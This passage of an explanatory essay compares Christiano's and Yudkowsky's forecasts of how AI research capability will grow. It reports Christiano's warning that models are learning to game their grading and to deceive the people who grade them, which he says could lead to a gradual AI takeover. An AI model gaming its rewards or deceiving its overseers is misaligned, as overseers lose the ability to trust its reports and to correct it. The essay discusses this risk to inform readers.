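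So far, this looks more like Christiano's prediction than Yudkowsky's. AI has become a mediocre researcher before becoming a great one, and it is speeding up human work before replacing it. In the reactor analogy, human researchers still supply many of the neutrons. We can't tell from the figures how long this stage will last. A success rate that doubles in seven months leaves little time between a useful assistant and an independent researcher, but agents could take years to master the hardest tasks, or master them all at once.

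### What Christiano says now

Christiano has been more accurate than Yudkowsky about AI's path through the economy, but he is still worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A takeover could come through steady improvement, with models getting a little better each month at deceiving the people who grade them.

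Yudkowsky also still expects disaster, and has called for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. He and Christiano disagreed about how smooth AI progress would be, not about whether AI is dangerous. In a 2021 comment, Christiano explained that he was predicting fairly continuous growth in AI performance, "not that AI isn't risky or even that risk will emerge gradually".
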